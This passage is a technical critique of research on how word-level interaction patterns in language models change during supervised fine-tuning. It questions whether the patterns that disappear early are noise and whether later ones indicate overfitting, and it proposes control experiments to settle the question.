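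The penalty also depends on Ren and colleagues' assumption that the noise in an interaction grows in proportion to the interaction's effect. In the variance result, the noise is the same size whether the effect is large or small, so it would only add a constant to the loss and leave the best solution unchanged. Ren and colleagues also assume that the noise is independent across interactions, although overlapping sets share masked outputs and so share noise. Both simplifications may be harmless, but "proven", the paper's word for the two-phase dynamics, is too strong.

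The formula explains even less about the first phase. Ren and colleagues describe this phase as a move from random initial interactions towards the solution for large $\sigma^2$. This description is sensible, but the formula gives only that solution, not how the random interactions disappear or how long this takes.

Finally, the formula uses no test data, so it can't distinguish a genuine six-word pattern from a memorised one. Both would appear late in training. Calling the second phase overfitting therefore requires separate evidence.

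### Whether the late patterns are overfitted

*Two-Phase Dynamics* compares the average interactions on training inputs with those on test inputs, separately for each order. It uses Jaccard similarity, the overlap between the two sets of average effects divided by their combined extent. In all four image networks tested, this similarity fell steadily as the order rose. Overfitting would explain the fall, but so would sampling error, which is larger for high orders because they amplify small irregularities. Comparing two halves of the training set with each other would help separate the two explanations.

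A second test used mislabelled images. The networks relied on much higher-order interactions for these than for correctly labelled ones, which fits the idea that memorising takes complicated patterns. However, the researchers had relabelled the images the networks were least confident about, so part of the difference may come from those images being hard to begin with.

*Two-Phase Dynamics* reports that test accuracy keeps rising in the second phase and that the networks learn useful and overfitted features at the same time. Ren and colleagues agree. In their account, the useful features lower both training and test loss, while the overfitted ones widen the gap between them. A model can therefore still be improving as the gap widens, and stopping training as soon as high-order interactions appear would lose some accuracy.

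The group's later work partly takes this into account. In *Technical Report*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide training into three phases. The first is the same as before. In the second, the network learns more complex interactions that generalise less well, but the test loss keeps falling, at a slowing rate. They use the term overfitting only for the last phase, when the gap keeps widening and the test loss may rise. They also judge interactions individually, by training a second network on the test set and checking whether it has the same interaction with the same sign.

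Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, applied this check to VGG-16. They split the Tiny-ImageNet training images into two halves and trained one network on each. After 256 epochs, the second network shared more than 70% of the first network's interaction strength at order one and 32.75% at order six. Complex interactions are less reliable on average. But about a third of the strength at order six carried over to a network trained on none of the same images, which is a lot for noise, even if some of the agreement is chance.

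Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* that the complex, mutually cancelling interactions that emerge late in training appear on only a few training inputs, which they call confusing samples. On the rest, the network continues to use simple interactions. Two networks with similar accuracy can have completely different confusing samples, and the random values in their early layers largely determine which inputs these are. An average over inputs can therefore make a whole model appear to be deteriorating when the change affects only a small part of the data.

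*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the strength of generalizable interactions declines with order, while that of non-generalizable ones peaks at middle orders. To test the second claim, the researchers added random noise to the weights of trained image networks and, separately, altered the input images to mislead the networks. In both cases, the strength of the new interactions peaked at middle orders, and adding more noise made the peak larger.

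This shows that damage produces a hump, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Cheng and colleagues then split a network's interactions into a declining part and a humped part by fitting two curves to the totals at each order. They caution that the split describes a general trend and can't be used to tell whether any particular interaction will generalise.

### Why a pretrained model needs a separate argument

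When a network is trained from scratch, the first phase almost certainly removes noise, because the initial interactions come from random weights and can't reflect anything about the task. A pretrained language model starts fine-tuning with interactions it learned from trillions of tokens, so researchers have to measure whether some of them are noise.

Available measurements suggest that pretrained models are quite unlike random networks. Zhang, Ren and Lou extracted interactions among ten words or phrases from language models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5, Phi-4 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Across all the models tested, including image networks, the average number of salient interactions ranged from about 10 to 79, out of roughly 2,000 possible. The 100 strongest interactions reproduced the masked outputs almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.997. Interactions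 involving eight to ten of the words or phrases were extremely rare in the language models, and different models shared many of the simplest interactions.

These tests scored the token that the model predicted. Fine-tuning studies score the correct label, which may not yet be the model's top prediction, and the word patterns behind a less likely answer could be noisier. So the result doesn't rule out a noisy starting point for fine-tuning, but it does mean that researchers can't assume one.

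The theory also gives no reason for complex interactions to vanish and later return during fine-tuning. Its first phase requires a large $\sigma^2$ at the start, but pretraining should already have made $\sigma^2$ small. From that starting point, the formula describes a shift from the old interactions to the new $w^*$.

Fine-tuning could still produce two phases in other ways. Interactions that help a model continue web text may be useless for labelling emotions, so fine-tuning would remove patterns that are noise only for the new task. Alternatively, the first updates might disturb the model and later ones might repair the damage. In that case, the patterns that came and went would not be among the model's interactions before fine-tuning. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to track a pretrained model's interactions step by step as it is fine-tuned.

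## Tracking word patterns through fine-tuning

In a May 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues tracked word patterns through seven fine-tuning runs. They report that the models first lost many complicated interactions and later gained many new ones. They call the first stage denoising and the second overfitting.

### Seven runs on three datasets

| Dataset | Task | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | Label the emotion in a Reddit comment | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
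| Unilaw-R1-Data | Answer Chinese legal exam questions, with written reasoning | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Databricks-Dolly-15k | Follow general instructions, such as summarising or brainstorming | Gemma-3-4B-it |

All five models were already instruction-tuned. The researchers trained each model for 30 epochs using LoRA at rank 8, with 64 examples per step and a peak learning rate of $1\times10^{-4}$.

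They extracted interactions among up to about ten words of each prompt, for the first token of the correct answer. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) kept only comments of 3 to 30 tokens when they built the emotion dataset *GoEmotions*, so ten words cover much of a typical comment. The first token of the answer doesn't always identify the label, because "disappointment" and "disapproval" may begin with the same token, depending on the model's vocabulary. About 17% of the comments also have more than one label.

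The first token is a tiny part of each answer in the legal dataset, where the reasoning and final answer together average about 950 tokens. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, built the dataset from multiple-choice exam questions and added reasoning generated mostly by the model DeepSeek-R1. The answers open with a tag that marks the start of the reasoning, so the first token may also be the same every time. If Zhang and colleagues kept that format, their legal runs tracked how the models learned to produce the tag, which has little to do with law.

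### Removed, preserved and newly emerged interactions

Let $\Omega_t$ be the set of salient interactions after $t$ training steps, so that $\Omega_0$ is the set before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues define three further sets:

$$R_t=\Omega_0\setminus\Omega_t \qquad P_t=P_{t-1}\cap\Omega_t \qquad E_t=\Omega_t\setminus P_t$$

The removed set $R_t$ contains the interactions that were salient before fine-tuning but aren't at step $t$. The preserved set $P_t$ starts out equal to $\Omega_0$ and loses any interaction that stops being salient. The newly emerged set $E_t$ contains everything else that is salient at step $t$. In the emotion example, the sorting might look like this:

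| Interaction | Step 0 | Step 500 | Step 1,000 | Set at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "broken", "again" | salient | salient | salient | preserved |
| "third", "and", "it's", "job" | salient | – | – | removed |
| "replacement", "great" | – | – | salient | newly emerged |
| "job" | salient | – | salient | newly emerged |

Under these definitions, the "job" interaction in the last row counts as newly emerged because it disappeared and came back, even though the model had it before fine-tuning. The preserved set can shrink but never grow, and an interaction whose strength fluctuates around the salience threshold will probably drop out of it eventually. After that, it will switch between removed and newly emerged, even if the model hardly changes. Some of the "new" interactions late in a run may therefore have been present before fine-tuning.

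### The two ratios

Zhang and colleagues score each set with two ratios. The generalizability ratio $\gamma$ is the share of a set's strength that a second model also shows:

$$\gamma=\frac{\sum_S |I_S|\,G_S}{\sum_S |I_S|}$$

$I_S$ is the effect of interaction $S$, and $G_S$ is 1 if $S$ is also salient in the second model with the same sign, and 0 otherwise. The uncancelled ratio $\rho$ is the share of a set's strength that remains after positive and negative effects cancel:

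$$\rho=\frac{\left|\sum_S I_S\right|}{\sum_S |I_S|}$$

These symbols are unrelated to the $\gamma_T$ and the correlation $\rho$ of the previous two sections. Suppose a set has four interactions:

| Interaction | Effect | Effect in the second model | $G_S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "broken" AND "again" | +2.0 | +1.1 | 1 |
| "replacement" OR "broken" | +1.0 | +0.3 | 1 |
| "great" AND "job" | −0.6 | +0.2 | 0 |
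| "third" | +0.4 | not salient | 0 |

The absolute effects add up to 4.0. The second model shares the first two interactions, so $\gamma=3.0/4.0=75\%$. The signed effects add up to 2.8, so $\rho=2.8/4.0=70\%$. If the effects were +2.0, −1.5, +1.0 and −1.4 instead, the absolute effects would add up to 5.9 and the signed effects to only 0.1, so $\rho$ would be below 2%.

A set of interactions that always pushed against the right answer would have a $\rho$ of 100%, so a high $\rho$ doesn't mean that a set helps. Small sets also tend to score higher by chance. If effects are equal in size and random in sign, $\rho$ averages 37.5% for a set of four interactions and about 8% for a set of a hundred.

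The value of $\gamma$ depends on the choice of second model. On GoEmotions, the researchers compared both Qwen models and Llama-3 with Llama-2, and Llama-2 with the smaller Qwen model. On the legal data, they compared the two Qwen models with each other. They always fine-tuned the second model on the same dataset as the first, so the two can agree because they learned the same shortcut from the same examples. For example, the link between a delivery company's name and annoyance would count as generalizable if both models learned it. The Dolly run has no $\gamma$ because the researchers fine-tuned only one model on that dataset.

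Before the first training step, the removed and newly emerged sets are empty, so both ratios would be zero divided by zero. To give the curves a starting point, the researchers set both ratios to 100% for newly emerged interactions and 0% for removed ones. They state that these values don't affect their comparisons, but the values do affect how the curves look. The curve for newly emerged interactions always starts at 100%, so any drop between its first two points is meaningless.

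### The five findings

Zhang and colleagues plot the number of interactions in each set, their strength at each order, and the two ratios during training. They summarise the plots in five findings.

Few new interactions emerge in the first stage and the vast majority emerge in the second, partly because the second stage is much longer. On GoEmotions, it is roughly 19 times as long if the first stage takes about 1,000 steps.

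Second, the few new patterns that appear early in fine-tuning look reliable, while the many that appear later look like noise. The later patterns are mostly high-order, less of their strength is also found in the second model, and their effects largely cancel each other out. The researchers also report that these patterns appear as the gap between training and test loss widens, which supports their reading that the model is overfitting.

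GoEmotions makes overfitting especially likely. Most comments had three raters, but Demszky and colleagues report that three or more agreed on a label for only 31% of comments. A model that learns to reproduce nearly every label over 30 epochs has to memorise some judgments that another rater wouldn't have made.

The third finding is that models lose interactions almost only in the first stage. This is partly because only interactions that were salient at the start can count as removed, so removal has to slow down once most of those are gone.

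The unstable extraction that Chen and colleagues found could also make interactions seem to vanish. Extracting twice from each model before fine-tuning would show how many appear to vanish for this reason, but Zhang and colleagues don't report doing this. Unstable extraction can't be the whole explanation, though, because it would produce new interactions about as fast as it removed old ones, and the curves show many removals and few new ones in the first stage. The number of salient interactions does seem to fall, unless the salience threshold rose as the models became more confident.

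According to the fourth finding, the removed interactions are mostly noise. They are mainly high-order, and both their ratios are close to zero. About half push the model toward the right answer, and the rest push it away.

However, if those effects cancel, removing them should barely change the model's score on the full prompt. Suppose the preserved interactions initially add up to 1, while the removed ones contribute +6 and −6. Ignoring the score with everything masked, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.73. After fine-tuning, the removed ones are gone and the preserved interactions add up to 3, for a probability of 0.95. The whole improvement comes from the preserved interactions getting stronger.

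In practice, the removed effects never cancel exactly, and what remains can matter when their total strength is large. If their total strength is 50 and $\rho$ is 2%, they still shift the score by 1, in a direction that may differ from comment to comment. Removing them could make the model more consistent. But the closer $\rho$ is to zero, the less their removal can explain why a model improves at its task.

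The preserved interactions are few and mostly low-order, and they have higher values of $\rho$ than the other sets. In most cases, the second model shares more than half of their strength. The set hardly changes after the first 1,000 steps, but its interactions keep getting stronger for the rest of the run.

The researchers describe this as SFT reinforcing good interactions that the model already had, which is much closer to the elicitation view than their main conclusion suggests. The second stage also isn't purely harmful, since the patterns they consider most reliable keep strengthening while the noisy ones accumulate.

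### Predicting the answer from one set at a time

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the preserved interactions are the "backbone" of the models' predictions. They compared four sets: preserved interactions, removed interactions, new interactions from the first stage, and new interactions from the second. They took the preserved and removed sets as they stood at the end of training. For each set $A$, they calculated $\rho$, the average signed effect per interaction, and the probability that the correct token would have if the set's effects were the entire score:

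$$p_A=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_{S\in A}I_S}}$$

If the effects in a set add up to 3, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. If they cancel completely, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

On test prompts, the preserved interactions and the new ones that appeared early in fine-tuning gave a lower loss, and contributed more per interaction, than the removed interactions and the new ones that appeared late. The result for the early new interactions does not fit well with the claim that SFT rarely learns anything reliable. There are few of them, but on a narrow task a few strong patterns could account for much of the model's improvement.

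The three measurements are not fully independent, because all of them are calculated from the same signed sum. The researchers divide its absolute value by the set's total strength to get $\rho$, divide the sum by the number of interactions to get the average contribution, and apply a fixed function to it to get the probability. A set whose effects cancel will score poorly on all three, so the test adds little to the evidence that the removed effects cancel.

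It is also unclear whether the removed interactions' effects were measured before or after fine-tuning. If the researchers used effects from the final model, each interaction's contribution was bound to be small, because removed interactions are by definition those with weak effects in that model. If they used effects from before fine-tuning, which seems more likely, they compared removed interactions that had not yet been fine-tuned with preserved interactions that 30 epochs had strengthened for the task. Measuring the preserved interactions before fine-tuning too would make the comparison fairer.

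Finally, the formula leaves out part of the full score, which is the model's score with every word masked. Suppose this masked score is −3 and the preserved effects add up to 4. Their sum is 1, which gives a probability of 0.73, but the formula gives 0.98. The test therefore ranks the sets but doesn't show that the preserved set reproduces the model's predictions. To show that, the researchers would have to compare the set's predictions with those of the full model.

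### No accuracy figures

Zhang and colleagues measure performance only by loss and report no accuracy for any of the seven runs, so the paper doesn't show whether the models labelled emotions better or worse after 30 epochs than after two.

The researchers also present their results almost entirely as curves, without tables of values. They used 20 prompts per setting to check that interactions are sparse, but they don't say how many prompts they used for the main curves. This makes it hard to judge whether a difference between two curves is larger than the normal variation between prompts.

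Cai and colleagues provide some of the missing figures for the legal data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same dataset, also with LoRA at rank 8 and a peak learning rate of $1\times10^{-4}$, but for five epochs. Accuracy on 800 held-out exam questions rose from 29.9% to 33.3%. On two broader sets of legal tasks, it rose from 57.8% to 58.6% on one and fell from 52.3% to 52.2% on the other.

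These gains are small. With 800 questions, a difference of 3.4 points is only about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two tests as independent. The result is equally consistent with SFT adding little here and with the model having learned something narrow. We also can't tell from it what another 25 epochs would have done.

### How long 1,000 steps is

Whether denoising is "extremely brief" depends on what we compare it with. With 64 examples per step, 1,000 steps cover 64,000 examples, more than any of the three datasets contains. Hugging Face's *GoEmotions* page lists 43,410 training examples, the legal dataset has 16,535, and TensorFlow's *databricks_dolly* page lists 15,014 for Dolly.

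| Dataset | Steps per epoch | 1,000 steps in epochs | Three epochs in steps | 30 epochs in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 678 | 1.5 | 2,035 | 20,348 |
| Unilaw-R1-Data | 258 | 3.9 | 775 | 7,751 |
| Dolly | 235 | 4.3 | 704 | 7,038 |

These figures depend somewhat on how the researchers divided the data. If they trained on all 58,009 emotion comments, 1,000 steps would be 1.1 epochs. Dolly has no separate test set, so they presumably held some examples back. If they held back a tenth, 1,000 steps would be 4.7 epochs.

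The first stage therefore takes up about 5% of the run on GoEmotions and 13% to 14% on the other two datasets. But few developers train for 30 epochs. Zhang and colleagues used a toolkit called LLaMA-Factory, whose *Supervised Fine-tuning* guide includes an example with the same LoRA rank, peak learning rate and warm-up fraction but only three epochs. On the legal data and Dolly, a three-epoch run would end before step 1,000, within the stage the researchers consider useful. Cai and colleagues' five epochs would take about 1,290 steps at this batch size, so the first stage would cover more than three quarters of their run.

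On GoEmotions, the first stage is shorter than a typical run. *Emo Pillars* (2025), a paper on emotion classification, reports fine-tuning on this dataset for three epochs, which would be about twice as long as the first stage. Demszky and colleagues found that BERT, a much smaller and older model, needed at least four epochs and overfitted when trained for longer. Four epochs would be nearly three times as long as the first stage.

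The learning rate complicates the comparison. Zhang and colleagues raised it gradually over the first tenth of training, or three epochs of a 30-epoch run, so on GoEmotions it had reached only about half its peak by step 1,000. If it rose linearly, as it usually does, the first 1,000 steps were equivalent to about 250 steps at the peak rate. The models' weights may therefore have changed quite little by the time the models lost most of the interactions that fine-tuning removed.

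In a three-epoch run with the same settings, the learning rate would peak after about 200 steps and fall almost to zero by the end. In the 30-epoch run, it peaks just as the shorter run would finish. The boundary between the stages could therefore fall at a different step in an ordinary run, or the second stage might hardly develop before training ends.

A 30-epoch run also repeats the same examples in every epoch after the first, which takes 678 steps on GoEmotions and about 250 on the other datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that collecting large fine-tuning datasets may add little, but they would have to vary the number of different examples to test that.

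## Whether the removed patterns are noise

The denoising view is right only if the patterns a model loses early in fine-tuning are unreliable. If they were useful, the same curves would show the model forgetting things. Zhang and colleagues call the lost patterns noise because their effects cancel, they involve many words, and a second model doesn't share them. All three are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but each can also be explained without noise, and they overlap too much to count as separate pieces of evidence.

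### Effects that cancel

If a group of patterns pushes the model towards the right answer about as often as away from it, the model gains little from the group on average. Patterns that encoded real knowledge of the task should mostly push towards the right answer, so this cancellation is some evidence that the patterns are noise.

The trouble is the advantage that small sets have on the uncancelled ratio $\rho$. For an even number $m$ of equally strong effects with random signs, its average is

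$$\mathbb{E}[\rho]=\frac{1}{2^m}\binom{m}{m/2}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi m}}$$

This gives 25% for ten effects and 14% for thirty. Because the removed set is much larger than the preserved set, it would have the lower $\rho$ even if the signs in both were equally random. A fairer measure would divide the absolute value of the signed sum by $\sqrt{\sum_S I_S^2}$. For equally strong effects with random signs, that ratio averages about 0.8 at nearly any set size.

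A $\rho$ well below the random level would mean that the effects offset each other systematically, which can happen when a model follows a sensible rule. Suppose a model raises the score for "annoyance" by 1 when at least two of five complaint words are visible, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. We can describe this rule with six OR effects: +1 for each of the five sets of four words, and −4 for the set of all five. If one complaint word is visible, it belongs to four of the five four-word sets, so the total is $4-4=0$. If two or more are visible, every four-word set contains at least one of them, so the total is $5-4=1$.

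The absolute effects add up to 9 and the signed effects to 1, so $\rho$ is 11%. No mixture of AND and OR effects describes this rule with a smaller absolute total, so the extraction method can't find a description with less cancellation. So a rule that any competent reader might use looks like a few complicated patterns that nearly cancel.

Effects that cancel in one prompt may also matter in another. In the film review from Kang and colleagues, "never" and "fails" each lower the score, and the pair raises it again. In a review that contains "fails" without "never", nothing offsets the negative effect. Deleting all three effects because they roughly cancel in the first review would make the model's score for the second less accurate.

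Another reason to expect cancellation before fine-tuning is that an untuned chat model may begin its answer with "The emotion" whatever the comment contains. Its score for "annoyance" as the first token is then low whether the words are all visible or all masked. Because all the effects, including the weak ones, must add up to the difference between those two scores, they have to cancel almost completely, even if the model interprets the comment correctly.

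### Patterns of many words

The best support for distrusting high-order patterns comes from work on their sensitivity to perturbations. In *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied networks whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. They approximated such a network by adding random perturbations to the inputs and early layers of an ordinary one. They proved that high-order patterns are more sensitive to these perturbations than low-order ones, which makes them harder to learn. In their experiments, the Bayesian networks had weaker high-order patterns than standard networks.

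Low-order patterns also carried over better between models when Chen and colleagues compared two sizes of BERT, LLaMA with OPT-1.3B, and two image networks. Order therefore seems to predict reliability on average.

However, a pattern's order is a poor test of whether that particular pattern is noise. Chen and colleagues' own example of an interaction, "raining cats and dogs", needs four words to mean heavy rain, but it is reliable English. Its order also depends on how we divide the text, and drops from four to two if we treat "cats and dogs" as a single unit. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian network can still learn complex patterns when the task requires them, by making its weights less uncertain.

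The arithmetic used to calculate high-order effects can also produce them by amplifying small irregularities. An independent irregularity of 0.05 in each output's log-odds changes a probability by at most slightly more than one percentage point, but it gives a six-word effect a typical size of 0.4. Zhang and colleagues introduce their method with an effect of about that size, in which "laws", "of" and "motion" together add 0.41 to the score for "acceleration".

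The extraction algorithm can smooth away some of these irregularities, up to a limit of 1% of the difference between the fully visible and fully masked scores. That difference changes during training. If fine-tuning makes a model more confident and the difference grows from 2 to 8, the limit rises from 0.02 to 0.08. The algorithm could then smooth away high-order effects that were visible at the start. This would exaggerate the early removal, but it wouldn't easily explain why many high-order effects appear later.

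How patterns are measured can matter a lot. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) extracted patterns from KataGo, a Go program that has beaten top human players. They chose five white and five black stones on each board and removed them in every combination. Most of the patterns they found were high-order.

They traced this mainly to the boards they created. Real games have similar numbers of white and black stones, so KataGo had mostly trained on balanced boards. Removing stones often left one side far ahead, and KataGo's estimate of White's advantage then levelled off instead of rising with each extra stone. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for the average score at each level of imbalance, the high-order patterns became much weaker. The correction was part of an optimisation that favours short descriptions, so it probably removed some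 genuine patterns too. Still, it's hard to argue that most of what KataGo had learned was noise, given how well it plays.

The same thing can happen in text whenever further evidence stops raising the score. Suppose the first two complaint words each raise the score for "annoyance" by 1, and further ones add nothing. With five complaint words, one of the shortest descriptions has five four-word effects of +1 each and a five-word effect of −3.

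### A different measure of order

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks have strong low-order and high-order interactions and weak ones in between, which seems to conflict with the idea that noise collects in the middle orders. The networks included BERT and three other language models, as well as models for images, 3D shapes and tables. This U-shaped distribution appeared early in training and stayed.

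"Order" has another meaning here. The index measures how two words $i$ and $j$ combine when $m$ of the other words are visible:

$$I^{(m)}(i,j)=\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\big]$$

At $m=0$, the index is the ordinary AND effect of the pair. At the highest order, every other word is visible, and the index is the sum of all the AND effects that include both words. A simple pair such as "broken" and "again" contributes the same amount at every order, so a high-order result can be strong without any pattern of many words.

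Deng and colleagues attribute the weak middle to learning. They argue that because there are many ways to choose a middle-sized context, the training signals from these contexts partly cancel. But averaging over contexts produces a U-shaped curve even without learning. With ten words, a pair has one possible context at $m=0$, 70 at $m=4$ and one at $m=8$. If the outputs contain only independent noise of size $\sigma$, the size of the index is typically $2\sigma$ at both ends and about $0.24\sigma$ in the middle.

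Pure noise therefore produces a U shape on this index and a hump on the one Zhang and colleagues use, so we can't identify noise from either shape alone.

In a more informative experiment, Deng and colleagues trained networks to favour interactions of particular orders. Networks that favoured low orders generalised better and were harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs. Those that favoured high orders fitted the training data and modelled structure better. These results give some reason to be suspicious of high-order interactions, at least on their index, but also suggest that removing them would make a network worse in some respects.

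### Patterns a second model lacks

If two models with different architectures use the same pattern, it's less likely to be an accident of either one. It's less safe to infer that a pattern found in only one model is noise, because a better model may have learned a useful pattern that a worse one missed. On GoEmotions, Zhang and colleagues judge Llama-3-8B by whether Llama-2-7B shares its patterns, so a way of detecting sarcasm that only Llama-3-8B had learned would count against it.

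The comparison is particularly unfavourable to removed patterns because the second model has also been fine-tuned on the same data. Suppose both chat models initially share a pattern that affects how they begin an answer, and fine-tuning removes it from both. The pattern then counts as non-generalizable because the second model no longer has it. A generalizability ratio $\gamma$ close to zero could therefore mean that fine-tuning had the same effect on both models. Comparing the removed patterns with the second model before its fine-tuning would settle this without any new training.

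Simple patterns are also more likely to match by chance. Ten words allow 20 single-word effects, counting AND and OR separately, but 420 six-word effects. If the second model has 12 salient single-word effects and 10 salient six-word effects, a randomly chosen effect with a random sign would match 30% of the time at order one and about 1% at order six. This favours the preserved set, which is mostly low-order.

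Unstable extraction lowers $\gamma$ as well, so even a perfect copy of a model might score well below 100%. The problem may be milder here because $\gamma$ gives more weight to strong effects. Zhang and colleagues could test this by comparing a model with itself.

These problems show why the three signs overlap. Small irregularities in a model's outputs produce effects that are mostly high-order, largely cancel out and rarely match another model's. A simple rule that the AND-OR description fits poorly also produces mostly high-order effects that largely cancel out, but these might match the effects in a second model that follows the same rule.

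### How the sorting favours strong, simple patterns

The preserved set would look better than the removed set even if fine-tuning did nothing, because a pattern must be salient at every measurement to count as preserved, and strong patterns are more likely to meet that requirement.

In a hypothetical example, a one-word pattern and a six-word pattern both have a true strength of 1.5, and the salience threshold is 1. The model never changes, but each output has a new random error of 0.25 at each measurement. The one-word pattern passes the threshold 92% of the time and the six-word pattern 70%, because the formula amplifies the errors more for six words. After ten measurements, 44% of such one-word patterns would still be in the preserved set, compared with 3% of the six-word patterns. A six-word pattern with a true strength of 5 would survive all ten measurements about 80% of the time.

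The result is a small set of strong, mostly simple patterns and a large set of weaker, more complicated ones. Some patterns exceed the threshold before fine-tuning only because of chance error, so they will tend to fall below it at the next measurement through regression to the mean.

Neither unstable extraction nor random variation can explain why so few new patterns appear in the first stage. Random variation also can't explain why the preserved patterns mostly favour the right answer. The sorting probably exaggerates a real difference between the sets, but we can't tell by how much from the published curves.

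The choice of threshold adds to the uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues set theirs at 15% of the largest effect, while Chen and colleagues used 5%. If the largest effect grows from 4 to 10 during fine-tuning, an unchanged effect of 1 stays salient at the 5% threshold but no longer counts as salient at 15%.

### Prompts no one would write

Almost all the outputs used to compute an interaction come from damaged prompts. An AND effect that involves only some of the selected words doesn't use the complete prompt's score. An OR effect uses it once, so a six-word OR effect combines one score from the complete prompt with 63 from damaged ones. Fine-tuning trains the model only on complete prompts, so any change in its answers to damaged ones is a side effect.

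There is no neutral way to hide part of an input. In images, replacing a patch with an average or zero value can add a grey or black spot that the model treats as information, and blurring removes fine detail but leaves coarse detail visible. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reviews these problems and concludes that a special mask token avoids them in text. That's plausible for BERT, which was pretrained to fill in masked words, but doubtful for the models the paper tested, GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA, which didn't learn what a mask means. Zhang and colleagues use a baseline vector meant to carry no information, but such a vector can still be unfamiliar to the model.

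This suggests another explanation for the early removal. Before fine-tuning, a chat model may label some damaged comments, ask for clarification on others, and remark on missing text in the rest. Which response it gives could depend on many words at once, which would create large, irregular, high-order effects. A few hundred training steps might teach it to begin every answer with an emotion label. The irregular effects would then disappear, even if the model understood complete comments no better than before.

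The denoising view is about how fine-tuning improves performance on ordinary prompts, so supporting it requires evidence that the removed patterns affect ordinary prompts as well as damaged text. The method does show a real change in the model's responses, because the masks stay the same throughout training. Erratic responses to damaged text could also be a weakness in practice, since users often send typos and cut-off messages.

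### A second study that includes SFT models

Wang and colleagues' study of knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", is a useful comparison. Their group is at Tongji University, but the study isn't fully independent because Wen Shen, one of its two corresponding authors, also co-wrote the interaction bottleneck paper with Quanshi Zhang.

They trained seven students from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families, with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, using six distillation methods on each. They compared these with the untrained students and with students given ordinary SFT. All the training used Dolly, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues used to fine-tune Gemma.

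Wang and colleagues measure effects differently from the fine-tuning study. They compute only AND effects, among up to 13 words of the instruction, and score the whole answer instead of its first token. They measure sparsity with the Gini coefficient, which doesn't require a salience threshold. It is zero if all effects are equally strong and close to one if a few effects account for nearly all of the total strength.

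Distillation made the patterns sparser, mainly by weakening complex ones. SFT didn't do this to a similar degree. Wang and colleagues suggest that only distillation has this effect, though they show the SFT results in plots without giving numbers.

The results for SeqKD, one of their six methods, make that suggestion hard to accept. SeqKD trains the student to predict answers written by the teacher model, which Wang and colleagues describe as effectively SFT on those answers. For the smallest GPT-2 student, SeqKD gave the highest Gini coefficient for complex patterns, 0.568 against 0.521 to 0.550 for the other methods. So SFT can make patterns sparser, and whether it does may depend on who wrote the answers, since a teacher model's answers are probably more uniform than those of Databricks employees.

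Timing would be the simplest way to reconcile the two studies. If fine-tuning removes complex patterns and later adds new ones, a single measurement at the end could miss the drop in between. But Wang and colleagues kept the version of each student that scored best on validation questions, which was not necessarily the last. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer.

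If the SFT models went through the same selection, the denoising view has a problem whether the best version came from early or late in training. If it came from the early stage, it should have been clearly sparser than the untrained student. If it came from later, the model was still improving while it accumulated the patterns that Zhang and colleagues call overfitting. ROUGE-L can keep rising after the test loss has begun to rise, so the model could still have been overfitting in the later case, but the later training would have been useful for something.

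The studies may also disagree because they started from different kinds of model. GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA had only been pretrained, while Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions. A first round of SFT might well need to add more than a later one.

Wang and colleagues' results also bear on the agreement test. They compared the strongest tenth of the effects in each student with the strongest tenth in its teacher. Chance would give an overlap of 10%. The overlap was 20% to 25% before distillation and at most 33% afterwards, even though the students had been trained to imitate their teachers. A model can apparently learn a lot from another while sharing only a minority of its strongest patterns.

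They also found that the better students tended to have sparser complex patterns overall but shared more of the teacher's strong ones. The correlation with performance averaged 0.81 for complex patterns and 0.34 for simple ones. If complex patterns were mostly noise, it would be odd for a student to benefit from copying its teacher's.

The closest thing to a direct test is adding a penalty on complex patterns during training. With SeqKD, the penalty raised ROUGE-L on the Dolly test questions for all seven students, by 0.05 to 1.7 points. Performance on other question sets also improved in most settings. In a separate test on one GPT-2 student, a stronger penalty made the patterns even sparser but eventually lowered the score.

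This is evidence that suppressing some complex patterns can help. It doesn't show that ordinary SFT works by suppressing them, and the penalty has other effects. To save computation, the penalty groups the words into at most three blocks and compares the model's scores with different blocks visible. It therefore can't separate a complex pattern from simpler ones inside a block, and probably penalises those too. It also exposes the model to masked text during training, which might improve performance by itself.

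### Experiments that would settle it

Researchers could control for random drift with little compute by adding a random low-rank change to the untuned model's weights, as large as the change LoRA makes in the first 1,000 steps, and sorting the patterns as before. If this removed a similar number of complicated, cancelling patterns, their disappearance during fine-tuning would not be evidence of learning. Fine-tuning on the same comments with shuffled labels would be a more demanding control. The model could still learn to answer with a single emotion word, but not which emotion fits which comment. Patterns that disappeared under both the real and the shuffled labels would probably have more to do with the answer format than with emotions.

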